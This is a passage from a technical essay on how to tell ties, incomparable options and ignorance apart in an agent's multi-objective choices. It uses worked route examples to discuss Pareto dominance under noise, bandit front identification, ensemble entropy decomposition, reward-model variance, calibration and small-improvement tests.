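Between B and A, k is 1 and they tie at a weight of 0.5. Between D and A, k is 1/16 and they tie at 1/17, far below any weight the operator would accept. A flat stretch therefore shows the weight at which its options tie. Whether that weight is correct, or the only acceptable one, depends on the operator.

An operator whose weight is exactly 0.5 needs a "tie" flag for these three routes. At exactly 0.45, no flag is needed because B is best. If the operator accepts any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, every pair of routes is incomparable, because the middle route always scores 5.5, while B scores above it and A below it at weights under 0.5, and the reverse is true at weights over 0.5.

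A flat stretch may not correspond to real routes. If the robot flips a fair coin each morning to choose between A and B, its long-run average is (5.5, 5.5), although it never drives a route with those scores. Biased coins give the other points on the line between A and B. When policies can randomise and only averages count, the averaging always makes the front flat between two neighbouring corners.

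Bends in the front are more informative than straight stretches. If the middle route scored (6, 6), it would tie with B at w = 0.4 and with A at w = 0.6, and the robot would choose it at every weight in between. On the straight stretch, a tiny change of weight around 0.5 switches the choice from one end to the other. The shape of the front is worth reporting because it shows how much the choice depends on the weight.

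### Dominance from noisy scores

All of this assumes exact scores. When scores are noisy, even identical routes can look like a trade-off. A and A′ have the same true scores, so any measured difference between them is noise and is equally likely to favour either route on each objective. If the errors are independent, the formula for unrelated options applies again. Neither route appears to dominate in half of experiments with two objectives, and in 94 per cent with five. In the rest, one route appears to dominate the other. Running more episodes makes the measured differences smaller but does not change these percentages.

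A detector can avoid this mistake by reporting dominance only when the evidence is strong enough. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, do this with two margins for options i and j:

m(i, j) = the smallest value, over all objectives, of j's score minus i's score

M(i, j) = the largest value, over all objectives, of i's score minus j's score

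If m(i, j) is positive, j is ahead on every objective and dominates i. If M(i, j) is positive, i is ahead on at least one objective, so j does not dominate it. The detector estimates both margins and subtracts an allowance for error from each. If m is still positive, it reports that j dominates i, and if M is still positive, it reports that j does not. If neither is still positive, it reports neither.

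The table applies a simple version of this rule to the routes. Each episode has a standard deviation of 1 and the allowance is two standard errors, so a margin of g requires 8/g² episodes of each route.

| Pair | Deciding margin | Episodes of each route | Verdict | Actual relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1 | Neither dominates | Incomparable for w from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A and D | 0.5 | 32 | Neither dominates | A is clearly better |
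| A and E | 0.1 | 800 | E dominates | E is better |
| A and A′ | 0 | No number is enough | Undecided | Tie |

The rule stops the detector from mistaking noise for a trade-off, because "undecided" is now a separate verdict. It still gives A and B the same verdict as A and D. Inconveniently, it needs only one episode of each route to reach a verdict on the operator's hardest choice, but 800 for the choice between A and E, which is trivial once the scores are known.

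Even 800 episodes is optimistic. The true difference then equals two standard errors, so the measured difference exceeds two standard errors only half the time on each objective, and only a quarter of the time on both if the errors are independent. A better method could not avoid the need for many episodes. *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* (Crépon, Garivier and Koolen, 2024) applies a lower bound, introduced by Garivier and Kaufmann in 2016, to any procedure that identifies the front with a chosen reliability. For two routes with normally distributed returns and equal numbers of episodes, each episode contributes evidence equal to one eighth of the squared margin, and 95 per cent reliability requires a total of 2.65. Confirming that E dominates A therefore takes at least 2,120 episodes on average, or 1,060 of each, while confirming that neither A nor D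 dominates the other takes at least 85 in total.

Minimum standards can remove some of the easy choices that non-dominance flags. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert point out that an option with very low performance on one objective can stay in the Pareto set because it does well on another, which may be unacceptable in a clinical trial. Their algorithm considers only options that meet fixed requirements, and it labels each rejected option as either failing a requirement or dominated by an acceptable option. They tested it on simulated data from a trial of secukinumab, an arthritis drug, with thresholds of 40 per cent for efficacy and safety. The 75 mg dose was so close to a threshold that checking whether it passed would have taken many samples. The algorithm could reject it without that check because the 150 mg dose dominated it.

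A minimum speed of 1 would also remove route D, but it would not remove a route that scored (1, 3.5). A does not dominate that route either, even though A beats it at every weight the operator accepts.

Detecting ties requires an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between A and A′ is poor evidence that they are equal. A test on only a handful of episodes would also miss the difference between A and E. In an equivalence test, the operator sets a margin below which a difference does not matter, such as 0.2 points. The detector reports a tie only if, on every objective, the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After 800 episodes of each route, the interval extends two standard errors, or 0.1 points, on either side of the estimate, and A and A′ pass about 91 per cent of the time.

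Passing this test justifies a "tie" flag even if the operator's weights are unknown. The weights add up to 1, so two routes that differ by less than 0.2 on each objective also differ by less than 0.2 in weighted score, whatever the weights are. The flag can still be wrong if an objective is missing, as with the school on route A′. The test also misses ties between routes whose scores differ widely on each objective. For example, A and B tie at a weight of exactly 0.5, but they are five points apart on both objectives.

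The choice of margin affects which options count as tied. E is ahead of A by 0.1, so with enough data an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 would also classify them as tied. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) applies the same idea to the front, defining an option as ε-Pareto optimal unless another beats it by at least ε on every objective. A therefore counts as optimal alongside E when ε is 0.2, but not when it is 0.05. An operator who wants every improvement that requires no trade-off needs a small margin, but halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed.

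### Finding the front with few episodes

Research on how to find a front economically goes by the name of Pareto set identification. It treats the task as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average scores and sees one noisy result each time. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model*, explain how the cost depends on each option's gap, Δ. For a dominated option, the gap is the largest margin by which another option dominates it. For an option on the front, it is roughly the smallest error in the scores that could put that option or a close rival in the wrong group. The number of samples grows in proportion to

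H = 1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + 1/Δ₃² + …

With all five routes open, the gaps are 0.1 for A, A′ and E, and 3 for B and D. H is about 300.2, of which the three nearly identical routes contribute 300. An efficient algorithm would use almost all its episodes to measure differences of a tenth of a point. If E closed, A and A′ would both be on the front with a gap of zero, so H would be infinite, and an algorithm that waits for enough evidence might never stop.

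Describing the options by known features can reduce the number of measurements the search needs. The same authors show that if a linear formula predicts every route's scores from a few features, such as distance and the number of junctions, the number of measurements depends on only as many gaps as there are features. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) uses gaps of this kind to choose prompts for language models.

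The size of the gaps can affect H far more than the number of options does. Saerens and colleagues list the value of H for eight standard test problems. One with 50 options and ten objectives has an H of about 16,000. Another has only five options and two objectives, but its H is about 238,000 because its gaps shrink so quickly from one option to the next.

Shan and colleagues' algorithm compares each language model with random opponents on one objective at a time, and stops testing a model once its status is clear. On the three collections of votes, it found the correct front in every trial. A version that kept testing every model until the end needed 4 to 17 times as many votes. But the method is poorly suited to finding ties. The guarantee that it will stop can fail if two models are exactly equal on one objective. The main experiments also leave out every vote of "tie" or "both bad",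 the answers most likely to be evidence that neither model was better. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that fully handling such votes is still an open problem.

An operator may prefer to watch the search and stop it when the front looks settled. Saerens and colleagues provide a measure of uncertainty for this. It is the average overlap between the learner's estimates for options on the current front and its estimates for those on the second front, the options that would be undominated if the first front were removed. On most of the test problems, lower uncertainty went with a more accurate front. In the molecule search, uncertainty fell sharply as the algorithm approached the true front, which it had largely recovered after about 30,000 evaluations.

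The measure ignores overlap between two options on the same front, so it can miss close pairs. Suppose A′ is closed and noise puts A on the estimated front with B and E. The second front then contains only D, which is far from all three, so the uncertainty is close to zero even though A does not belong on the first front. Saerens and colleagues describe this failure in their five-option problem, where a near-optimal option could stay on the estimated front without overlapping much with the distant options on the second front. More samples or less noise restored the expected relationship. A detector that used this measure would also need to check pairs within the front.

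### Comparing results across many tasks

An average score also hides how results vary from one task to another. Jansen and colleagues compare classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, on many datasets and several criteria at once. In their main example, two classifiers have the following results on four datasets:

| Dataset | Training time of both | Accuracy of C2 (per cent) | Accuracy of C3 (per cent) |
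|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | 75 | 99 |
| 2 | Fast | 85 | 91 |
| 3 | Fast | 91 | 85 |
| 4 | Slow | 96 | 75 |

C3 is more accurate on the first two datasets and C2 on the last two, so neither dominates if each dataset counts separately. But a user who is equally likely to meet any of the four cares only about the overall spread of results. In reverse order, C3's results match C2's except that C3 has 99 per cent where C2 has 96 per cent, so C3 is the better choice for that user.

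Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) makes this reasoning precise. One classifier dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits the criteria, and higher under at least one. The method can use the size of differences in accuracy while treating "fast" and "slow" only as an order. The GSD-front is the set of classifiers that no other dominates, and Jansen and colleagues prove that it lies within the Pareto front. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) had already used the relation to rank classifiers. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) developed a related test for language models that accounts for how the metrics vary together.

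Jansen and colleagues' test for the GSD-front assumes that a classifier is dominated, and places it on the front only if the data contradict this for every rival. This is a sensible default for a detector because a shortage of data then leads to fewer claims of non-dominance. They tried the test on seven classifiers and 80 datasets, with accuracy, training time and prediction time as the criteria. They found that the support vector machine was not dominated by four of its six rivals, and this result would have held even if up to seven of the datasets had been unrepresentative. The test was inconclusive for the other two rivals, which does not show that either is better than the support vector machine or equal to it.

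The method has two limitations as a detector of incomparable options. It assumes that no two classifiers are equivalent, so it cannot report a tie. It also accepts every utility function that fits the criteria, including ones that give speed almost no weight. At w = 0.01, route D scores 3.465 and route A scores 3.05, so neither dominates the other under GSD, even though D does not score higher at any weight the operator accepts.

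## Using entropy, confidence and disagreement between trained models

Most trained agents already produce numbers that look like measures of doubt. A policy gives a probability for each action, a model of the operator's preferences gives the chance that one route beats another, and developers often train several copies of a model and compare their predictions. These scores avoid the Pareto front's most common false alarm, which is flagging a pair that has a clear winner because neither option dominates the other. A and D are such a pair, but a policy trained on any weight the operator accepts would almost always choose A, so its score would show little doubt. The scores are a reasonable way to find pairs without a clear winner, but they are much worse for telling apart ties, incomparability and ignorance, because all three can produce the same value.

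### Scores from a single model

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If the policy chooses option i with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A policy that chooses between two routes 50/50 has one bit of entropy, the maximum for two options. At 10/90 it has 0.47 bits, and if it always takes the same route it has none.

Suppose the robot's policy chooses 50/50 between the options in each of three pairs. A and A′ tie. A and B are incomparable under the operator's weight range. E is better than A, but the robot has driven E only twice and has not learned this yet. The entropy is one bit in all three cases, so no entropy threshold can distinguish them. Wang rightly raises this objection to treating high entropy as the sign of a hard choice, and extends it to perplexity, a related measure for language models.

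Entropy also depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the routes. Many policies use a temperature, T, to turn a difference in score, d, into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At a weight of 0.55, A leads B by 0.5. With T = 1, the policy chooses A 62 per cent of the time and has 0.96 bits of entropy. With T = 0.1, it chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time and has 0.06 bits. A designer who raised the temperature to make the robot explore more streets would also get more flags.

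Models of people's preferences have a similar problem. A reward model learns a score for each option from the choices people make. The standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, uses the formula above with T = 1, where d is the difference between two learned rewards. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that this model can represent a split vote only by shrinking that difference. If half of a firm's customers want A and half want B, the model gives both routes the same reward, as it does for A and A′.

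A detector needs the probability that E has a higher average than A, rather than the probability that E wins a single run. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 1 on each objective, with independent errors, and the weight is 0.5. E is certainly better on average, but it beats A on only 54 per cent of single runs. A perfect forecast of the next run would therefore have 0.995 bits of entropy, close to the maximum of 1, even though the choice is easy.

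### Splitting entropy into noise and ignorance

Developers can separate some of these causes by training an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task. The members usually differ in their random seed, which fixes a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data, or in the sample of data they learn from. If every member gives A a 50 per cent chance, they agree that the outcome is unpredictable. If half are sure of A and half are sure of B, they have learned different things. The usual formula separates these two situations:

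entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The left-hand side is the total entropy. The average entropy is the standard estimate of noise. Mutual information measures how much the prediction depends on which member makes it, and is the standard estimate of ignorance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls this split standard for choosing which data to collect, deciding when a model should abstain, and spotting unfamiliar inputs.

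| Pair | Members' probabilities for A | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′, a tie | All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B, after evenly split answers | All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B, if members adopted different acceptable weights | Half 0, half 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and E, with too little data on E | Half 0, half 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual information distinguishes members that are all undecided from members that contradict each other, which policy entropy cannot do. But it is zero both for the tie and for an incomparable pair on which people split evenly. It is one bit both when the robot lacks data on E and when the members hold different acceptable weights. The designer can interpret the contradiction only if they know why the members differ.

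*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information, when used as a measure of ignorance, is not highest under complete ignorance. For example, if the robot knew nothing about two routes, its members' probabilities might be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The total entropy would then be one bit and the average entropy 0.72 bits, leaving 0.28 bits of mutual information. A detector with a threshold of half a bit would miss this case.

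*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes a further distortion in small ensembles. Five members that are all certain can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so their mutual information can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. When the members nearly agree, the formula counts most of the uncertainty as noise. If four members are certain of A and the fifth gives it 90 per cent, the average entropy, which is the noise estimate, is 0.094 bits and the mutual information is 0.048 bits. The paper proves that, for two options, no other set of five predictions with the same total entropy has a smaller noise estimate.

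They also trained ensembles of image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, they became more accurate and both scores fell, but ignorance fell faster and made up only about 20 per cent of the total for the largest networks. Adding members to the ensemble raised that share. A developer who gives the robot a larger model, or a different number of models, should therefore choose the flagging threshold again.

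### Adding data and watching the disagreement

More data should remove ignorance, so the obvious check is to collect some and see whether mutual information falls. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive how fast it should fall when the model is able to represent the truth. For two outcomes and a large dataset,

mutual information ≈ v / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability and v is the variance of the predictions. The result is in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. Since v is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so is mutual information. If the members' predictions centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, mutual information is about 0.029 bits. Four times as much data should halve the standard deviation and reduce mutual information to about 0.007 bits.

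Disagreement that does not fall this way can look like incomparability when it is caused by unstable training. For four classification tasks, Jain and Bates resampled each dataset many times, trained models with several seeds on every version, and compared the disagreement due to resampling with the disagreement due to seeds. Resampling caused only 11 per cent as much disagreement as seeds did on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, 30 per cent as much on the much larger ImageNet, 37 per cent on news articles and 66 per cent on 900 images of skin lesions. They suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. A developer can use the same design to report the two parts separately, but it requires training many more models.

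**Shared bias** causes the opposite mistake, because models that make the same error agree. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained ten networks on artificial data from a curve with a complicated region that had almost no noise. The networks failed to learn the curve in that region, but their disagreement there was low and their noise estimate was too high. *JUCAL* (2026) mentions an extreme case, in which an ensemble of linear models is applied to a highly non-linear problem and counts its own errors as noise.

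The school on A′ would have the same effect, because members with no information about schools would all agree on the false tie. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, on data the models have not seen or with an expert's help, and treating any estimate of ignorance as a lower bound.

The new data may also **never cover the conflict**. Suppose the operator's exact weight is 0.55, but the training comparisons involve only A against D, B against D and E against A. B beats D and E beats A at every weight, and A beats D at any weight above 1/17. Even a million such comparisons would narrow the weight only to between 1/17 and 1. The members might keep disagreeing about A and B, which would look like incomparability, or they might all settle near the same default weight, such as 0.5, and agree on a false tie. The designer needs comparisons of A and B, or of other pairs with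 a similar trade-off.

Disagreement can also shrink when the options are incomparable. If the operator has to name a winner between A and B and picks one arbitrarily each time, every member will eventually learn a probability of 50 per cent. Mutual information then falls to zero, just as it does when data settles the choice between A and E. If the members converge on a high probability for E, the robot has found a winner, but if they converge on 50 per cent, the pair could be tied or incomparable.

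### Doubts about the split

Several studies give reason to doubt that the two estimates measure different things. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark in which the two estimates ranked images in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Reward models usually start from pretrained language models, so the higher figure is the greater concern for a detector built from these estimates.

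*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a 2025 proof that ensemble scores are guaranteed to track ignorance only when there is no noise. The same work found that these scores performed almost at random on ambiguous questions. This is a serious weakness in a detector of incomparable options, which are likely to produce this kind of noisy answer.

A simple way to test a noise estimate is to change the model and see whether the estimate changes. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that a question's ambiguity should not depend on which model answers it. On AmbigQA, a collection of questions that often have several readings, ambiguity scores based on smaller models' answers were up to 4.2 points worse, on a 100-point scale, at identifying ambiguous questions than scores from larger models of the same family. The pattern was weaker on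 another dataset, where one family showed the reverse. A developer could test the robot the same way by retraining it with a larger network and checking whether the noise estimate for A and B stays the same.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. Ensemble disagreement tracked the model's errors, while a separately learned ambiguity score tracked disagreement between people. But the second result held only where the data included labels of human disagreement. A model can apparently learn to separate its own errors from human disagreement if people supply examples of the difference, which most preference datasets lack.

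### What reward ensembles have shown

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much similar reward models disagree about chatbot answers. They partly trained one model, based on Google's Gemma-2B, on about 50,000 pairs of answers, each labelled with the preferred one. They froze this model and trained ten small output layers (heads) on top of it with the same data. For each prompt in four categories of RewardBench (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), they calculated the variance of the ten rewards for the better answer. The variances ranged from about 3 to 14, with an average above 4 in every category.

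That variance alone would be a poor detector. Heads can differ by a constant, which doesn't affect any choice, and members with different weights can disagree about a route's score while agreeing on its rank. A and A′ both score 5 at a weight of 0.4 and 6 at a weight of 0.6, so the difference between them is zero at both weights. The difference between A and B is −1 at 0.4 and +1 at 0.6. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured the variance of the difference between the better and the worse answer, and found it substantial too.

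RewardBench labels one answer in every pair as better. If those labels are right, none of the heads' disagreement comes from incomparability. Much of it may not come from a shortage of data either. Training a linear head on a frozen model is a convex problem with no separate local optima, so longer training should bring the heads' predictions together. The heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the disagreement is probably left over from their random starting values. The shared frozen model also hides any disagreement about which features of an answer matter.

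The variance was still useful for making training more cautious. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2 in the usual way and 80 with a penalty for moving towards answers with uncertain rewards. With the penalty, 5 per cent ended up worse than the original model, compared with 29 per cent without it, and the average reward did not differ significantly. But such a penalty can settle a hard choice without anyone noticing. If the members' weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, A, B and a middle route with scores of (5.5, 5.5) all average 5.5, but only the middle route has the same score at every weight. A robot with this penalty would choose the middle route, whether or not its operator wanted a compromise.

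Some ensembles disagree by design. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble of reward models so that the share of members preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60 per cent of customers want A and 40 per cent want B, a single model that always picks a winner has a squared error of at least 0.16, while an ensemble with 60 per cent of its weight on members that prefer A has an error of zero.

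Eight reward models, based on Meta's Llama-3-8B, were trained on each of four datasets. Three datasets contained human votes, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 people per comparison, and the fourth used ten artificial raters. Each new model's training focused on the errors left by the earlier ones. On unseen prompts, combining two to four models was enough to beat the best possible score for a single model that always picks a winner, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

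In this kind of ensemble, high mutual information means that people disagree, not that the models lack data. Halpern and colleagues also assume that no member gives two answers the same reward. If customers who find A and A′ equally good pick at random, half of the ensemble's weight will go to members that strictly prefer A, and the tie will look like strong disagreement. When the data does not record who cast each vote, infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares, so the members may not correspond to real groups of customers.

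### Predicting the variance directly

A reward model can also predict how much people's opinions vary, without an ensemble. The idea goes back to Louis Thurstone's work on paired comparisons in the 1920s. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to chatbot training by replacing each single reward with a distribution. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) then tested whether reward models could identify pairs that people disagreed on. Ordinary models did slightly worse than chance, even after training on every person's answer, while models that predicted a mean and a variance did better.

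In the usual version, the score of each option i follows a normal distribution with mean rᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. The probability that option 1 wins is then

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation, for example, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The gap is especially awkward for a detector, because when the two means are equal, the probability is 50 per cent whatever the standard deviations are.

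They fix the scale by adding two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which they call anchors. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles for the probabilities that an option's score exceeds each threshold, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 5 and 6. A route with an 84 per cent chance of exceeding 5 and a 16 per cent chance of exceeding 6 has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the chances are instead 60 and 40 per cent, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 2, so opinion about the route is much more divided.

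Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with several votes per comparison. After training on the MultiPref dataset with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model chose the better answer in 71.7 per cent of RewardBench pairs. The mean-and-variance model did so in 73.2 per cent without anchors and 80.4 per cent with anchors from a DeepSeek model. The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, fell from 0.209 for the ordinary model to 0.167 with anchors. On PPE-P, another benchmark, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate, at 59.3 per cent against 58.2.

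The anchors came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, not from several people rating each answer, so the predicted variance may partly measure how hard the judge's rating is to predict. Even with better anchors, a model that predicts each route's distribution separately can give the same result for a tie and for a pair that divides the customers. Suppose customers' weights are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. Their scores for A, A′ and B then all range from 5 to 6, with the same mean and variance. But a customer who scores A highly gives A′ the same score and B a low one, a connection that the separate distributions don't capture.

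### Miscalibration and recalibration

All of these scores depend on the model's probabilities being about right. If an underconfident model gives A a 55 per cent chance of beating D when the figure should be 95, the entropy is 0.99 bits instead of 0.29, and the detector flags a pair with a clear winner. If people split evenly between A and B but an overconfident model gives A 95 per cent, the entropy is 0.29 bits and the detector may miss the pair.

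Overconfidence can also make noise look like ignorance in an ensemble. Suppose half the members give A 45 per cent and the other half 55 per cent. Mutual information is then about 0.007 bits. If every member exaggerates its small lean, moving the predictions to 5 and 95 per cent, mutual information rises to 0.71 bits, and the detector would treat the pair as needing more data. The average prediction is 50 per cent in both cases, so single answers about this pair cannot show which set of predictions is right. *JUCAL* addresses this problem by calibrating the noise and ignorance estimates jointly, but it has to use other pairs to determine how confident the members should be.

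The simplest way to correct a single model is temperature scaling, which adjusts T in the formula for choice probabilities until the predictions match a fresh set of answers. The underconfident model would need a temperature of about 0.07 to turn 55 per cent into 95. After scaling, the percentages in a threshold such as "flag anything between 40 and 60 per cent" correspond to how often the options are actually chosen. But scaling does not change how a detector ranks pairs by entropy, so a model that ranks an easy pair as harder than a hard one still will. It also leaves every prediction of 50 per cent unchanged, including a false tie caused by a missing objective.

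Calibration on average is a weak guarantee. If the order of the options is random, a model that gives 50 per cent to every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which the estimate of ignorance has to match the real spread of probabilities among the cases that the model treats alike. For example, among 100 pairs that a model treats alike, people may be evenly split on every pair, or they may all agree on the first option in half the pairs and on the second in the rest. One answer per pair cannot distinguish these situations, because both produce about 50 votes for the first option. With answers from two people per pair, the answers match about half the time in the first situation and always in the second.

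A model that met this standard would reliably estimate how evenly people's answers split. If answers split evenly between A and A′, and also between A and B, the model would correctly estimate one bit of noise for each pair, although only A and A′ are tied.

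## Testing choices with small improvements

The small-improvement test can distinguish the tie between A and A′ from the incomparable pair A and B, which entropy cannot do. Following the small improvement argument, the tester makes one route slightly better and checks whether the agent now prefers it to the other. If the agent does not, the two routes were not tied.

The argument's key step is that anything better than A is also better than whatever ties with A. This follows from transitivity, the rule that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Suppose that A and B tie and that E is better than A. Then E is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so E is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as E, then A would be at least as good as E, because A is at least as good as B. That contradicts the assumption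 that E is better than A, so E is better than B.

The decision theorist Leonard Savage suggested a similar test in 1954, using small sums of money to tell indifference from preference. In *Hard Choices*, Chang traces its use as an argument for incomparability to Ronald de Sousa in 1974.

### Running the test on an agent

The tester raises one score of one option by a known amount and has the trained agent make the same choice many times with everything else fixed. The tester repeats this for other amounts and plots how often the agent picks the improved option against the size of the improvement. With 400 repetitions at each amount, the measured frequency will usually be within 5 percentage points of the true one.

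To improve an option, the tester has to change something the agent observes, such as the predicted travel time, or let the agent plan or train again with the new score. Many trained policies do not use rewards while acting, so raising the reward for speed after training would not affect their choices, and a tie would look like incomparability. The tester should also vary the order of the options, because some agents break ties by taking whichever option comes first.

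Suppose the tester raises A's speed by 0.5, from 8 to 8.5. At a single weight of 0.5, the improved A scores 5.75 and B scores 5.5, so the tie breaks. But suppose the agent prefers a route only when every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 favours it. At 0.4, the improved A scores 5.2 and B scores 6, so the agent still has no preference. In general, if A's speed rises by x, A beats B at weight w when

(10 + x)w > 5

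This is hardest to satisfy at the lowest weight, 0.4, where x has to be more than 2.5.

The table shows how often, in per cent, five kinds of agent would pick the improved A. Each agent flips a coin when it has no preference. The noisy agent uses the choice formula from the previous section with a temperature of 1. The last column is a control in which the agent chooses between the improved A and the original.

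| How the agent chooses | A against B, no rise | Rise of 0.5 | Rise of 1 | Rise of 2 | Rise of 3 | Control: A raised by 0.5 against original A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 0.5, exact scores | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One weight of 0.5, noisy choices | 50 | 56 | 62 | 73 | 82 | 56 |
| New weight from 0.4 to 0.6 each time | 50 | 62 | 73 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| All weights from 0.4 to 0.6 must agree | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
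| One weight of 0.48, misses differences of up to 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

A gradual rise does not prove that the agent has a single weight, because an agent that accepts the whole range and draws a new weight each time produces one too, just as the noisy agent does. The control distinguishes the two by offering the improved A against the original. More speed is better at every weight, so the agent that redraws its weight always picks the improved A. The noisy agent picks it only 56 per cent of the time, because the gain of 0.25 in weighted score is as easy to miss in this comparison as in the one with B.

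When all weights must agree, the curve has a flat stretch, or insensitive band, and its edges are a measurement of the weight range. The lower edge is the speed of about 6.33 found earlier for the slowed versions of A, below which B wins at every acceptable weight. The upper edge is 10.5, above which A does. If A's speed is s, the two routes tie at

w = 5 / (s + 2)

The edges of the band therefore correspond to weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A tester who knows that a range of weights produces the band can recover the range without asking anyone to state a weight.

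The band also limits how large a "small" improvement can be. If the operator accepted only weights from 0.49 to 0.51, A would win at every one of those weights after a rise of just over 0.2. A tester who started with a rise of 0.5 would wrongly report a tie. It is safer to start with the smallest improvement that the agent reliably notices in the control and work upwards.

An agent that maximises one exact weighted sum cannot have incomparable options. If two options have different sums, the agent already prefers one. If their sums are equal, improving either option on an objective with a positive weight breaks the tie. If such an agent seems to have incomparable options, the likely explanations are noise, rounding or an improvement that never reached the agent.

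### Agents that miss small differences

The main false positive comes from an agent that has a single scale of value but cannot notice small differences on it. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) questions the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, because people cannot perfectly distinguish levels of utility. Luce's example was a long row of coffee cups, each with one gram more sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the first and last cups taste very different.

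A semiorder describes this kind of chooser. Each option has a score u, and the chooser prefers X to Y only if

u(X) > u(Y) + δ

where δ is a fixed threshold. The last agent in the table has a threshold of 1 and a single weight of 0.48, which gives A a score of 5.4 and B a score of 5.6. Its insensitive band runs from a speed of 6.33 to 10.5, exactly as if it required all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 to agree. No amount of extra data on choices between B and versions of A with different speeds would tell these two agents apart.

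Real choosers rarely have such a sharp threshold. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) showed 113 people pairs of lines, told them that one line in each pair was longer, and paid them more for choosing it. The longer line was always 240 pixels long. When people had to pick a line, they chose the longer one on 49.7 per cent of trials if the difference was one pixel, 69 per cent if it was five and 99 per cent if it was 30. Length is a single scale and one line was always longer, so no pair was incomparable. But a tester who lengthened one of two equal lines by a pixel would probably have seen no effect.

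In other trials, people could also say that they were indifferent and let a computer flip a coin. They used this answer inconsistently. For the closest pair, which everyone saw five times in this format, only one person reported indifference every time. A single report of indifference is therefore weak evidence of a tie.

Chang advises making improvements bigger when they fall within the margin of error. In her dessert example, that means two dollops of cream on the pie and an extra pinch of cinnamon. The control in the table serves the same purpose by showing whether the agent notices the improvement. But an agent with a threshold can pass the control and still produce a false positive. If A's speed rises by 2.2, the agent with a weight of 0.48 gives A a score of about 6.46. The agent notices that this is 1.06 more than the original A's score, but it doesn't notice the smaller difference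 of 0.86 from B's score. It therefore prefers the improved A to the original but not to B, even though it has only one scale.

Two successive improvements can rule out a fixed threshold. Suppose the agent prefers A with a speed of 9 to A with a speed of 8, and prefers a speed of 10 to a speed of 9. With a fixed threshold δ, each preference requires a score difference of more than δ, so the slowest and fastest versions differ by more than 2δ and B's score cannot be within δ of both. If the agent has no preference between B and any of the three versions, its threshold is not fixed. It could still score options on a single scale if it is vaguer about B's score than about A's.

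### Improving both options in turn

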